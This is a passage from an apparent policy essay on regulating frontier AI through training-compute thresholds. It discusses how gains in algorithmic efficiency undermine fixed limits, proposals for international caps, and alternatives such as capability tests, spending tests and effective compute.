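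Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), argue that better methods let more developers reach a given capability and also let every developer get more capability from the compute it already has. Those with the most compute therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, even as older ones spread. The authors want governments to prepare defences while only a few companies have a new dangerous ability.

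The MIT data fit this account. When the researchers included small developers, the least compute needed to score a modest 15 percent on MMLU-Pro fell about 8,000-fold in roughly two years. They don't show the results behind that figure, and distilled models may account for part of the fall. Even if the fall were much smaller, a compute threshold would give early warning of a new ability but couldn't contain it for long.

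### Proposals for international limits

Some researchers want governments to agree on a compute threshold above which training would be illegal everywhere. A developer efficient enough to train a dangerous model below the threshold is a much more serious problem for such a treaty than for a reporting rule, because the treaty is supposed to prevent dangerous models from existing.

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI describes a plan in which states ban training runs above a set size, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track the production of new chips. As methods improve, the states would have to lower the limit. They would also have to watch smaller clusters, because a dangerous run would eventually fit on computers that nobody monitors. Barnett thinks governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need to restrict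 research into better methods as well.

A single Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 10²² FLOP in a year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, methods would have to become about 10,000 times as efficient before one such chip could produce it in a year. This would take a little over eight years if efficiency grew 3-fold a year, about five years at 6-fold, and just over two at 60-fold, the top of Barnett's range. These extrapolations are too long to rely on, but they illustrate why Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and a threat to any fixed limit.

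*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators track how well models do on standard tests and adjust the limit when a model reaches a given level with less compute than any before it. This amounts to basing C on the most efficient model known and avoids having to guess g in advance. However, the regulator would learn of each improvement only after someone had trained the model, so it would still need a margin for the next improvement.

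The limit might slow the search for better methods, since researchers need compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine caps with other legal measures. The drafters of a treaty that stops 10²⁶ FLOP runs but allows plenty of 10²⁴ FLOP runs should therefore plan for g to stay well above 1.

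Barnett favours limiting training because it is much easier to control than the use of trained models. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and other states can't verify that a developer has deleted every copy. This is a good argument for a generous safety margin in a treaty, because an efficient developer that trains a dangerous model under the limit just once could leave it in circulation permanently.

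### What could replace compute

Regulators could instead rely on capability tests, a company's spending or its effective compute. Each requires them to know something that a FLOP count doesn't:

| Basis for the rule | What the regulator has to know | When it can know |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of operations and a margin for efficiency | Before training |
| Capability tests | Which abilities are dangerous and how to bring them out | Once the model is at least partly trained |
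| Spending or revenue | The company's accounts | Before training |
| Effective compute | Number of operations and the developer's multiplier | After testing related models |

Capability tests account for differences in efficiency, because a dangerous model fails the test however little compute its developer used. They are the best basis for deciding what a developer must do about a particular model, but they are less suitable for deciding which models to look at, since they come late and testing every new model would be expensive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also rejects them as the main trigger because no set of tests covers every possible risk.

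New York's original law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A company-wide test can cover all of a developer's models, including an unusually efficient small one, which is an advantage when efficiency varies so much among them. Financial accounts are also easier to audit than FLOP counts.

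Spending depends on the price of chips as well as their number, so falling prices would let developers do more computing under the same spending limit. The revenue test that replaced the spending limit in New York is a sensible way to spare small businesses from paperwork, but it is even less closely tied to risk. A company with rich investors and few customers could train a very capable model and avoid the heavier duties.

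Effective compute is the most attractive alternative in theory, and Heim and Koessler agree that it tracks risk better than raw compute. But each developer's multiplier is hard to find. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's multiplier of 6.8 over GPT-5, for example, comes from CAISI's finding that the two models were equally capable. A regulator that already has those test results doesn't need to calculate effective compute.

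Effective compute is useful only for a model that nobody has tested yet. The regulator could estimate the multiplier from a small model trained with the same method, but past variation suggests that the estimate would often be wrong by a factor of 4. A planned run of 10²⁵ FLOP with an estimated multiplier of 5 would have an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a plausible range of about 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so the regulator wouldn't know whether the run was above a limit of 10²⁶. The developer would also have a reason to make the small model look worse than it is.

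The most workable arrangement is probably a low compute threshold that triggers only notification and testing. A developer could avoid further duties by showing that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, and the regulator could designate dangerous models below the threshold. The EU can already designate such models, but it has to know about them first. Anyone can download and test an efficient open model, while a closed one trained below the threshold is harder to find because its developer may have no duty to report it.
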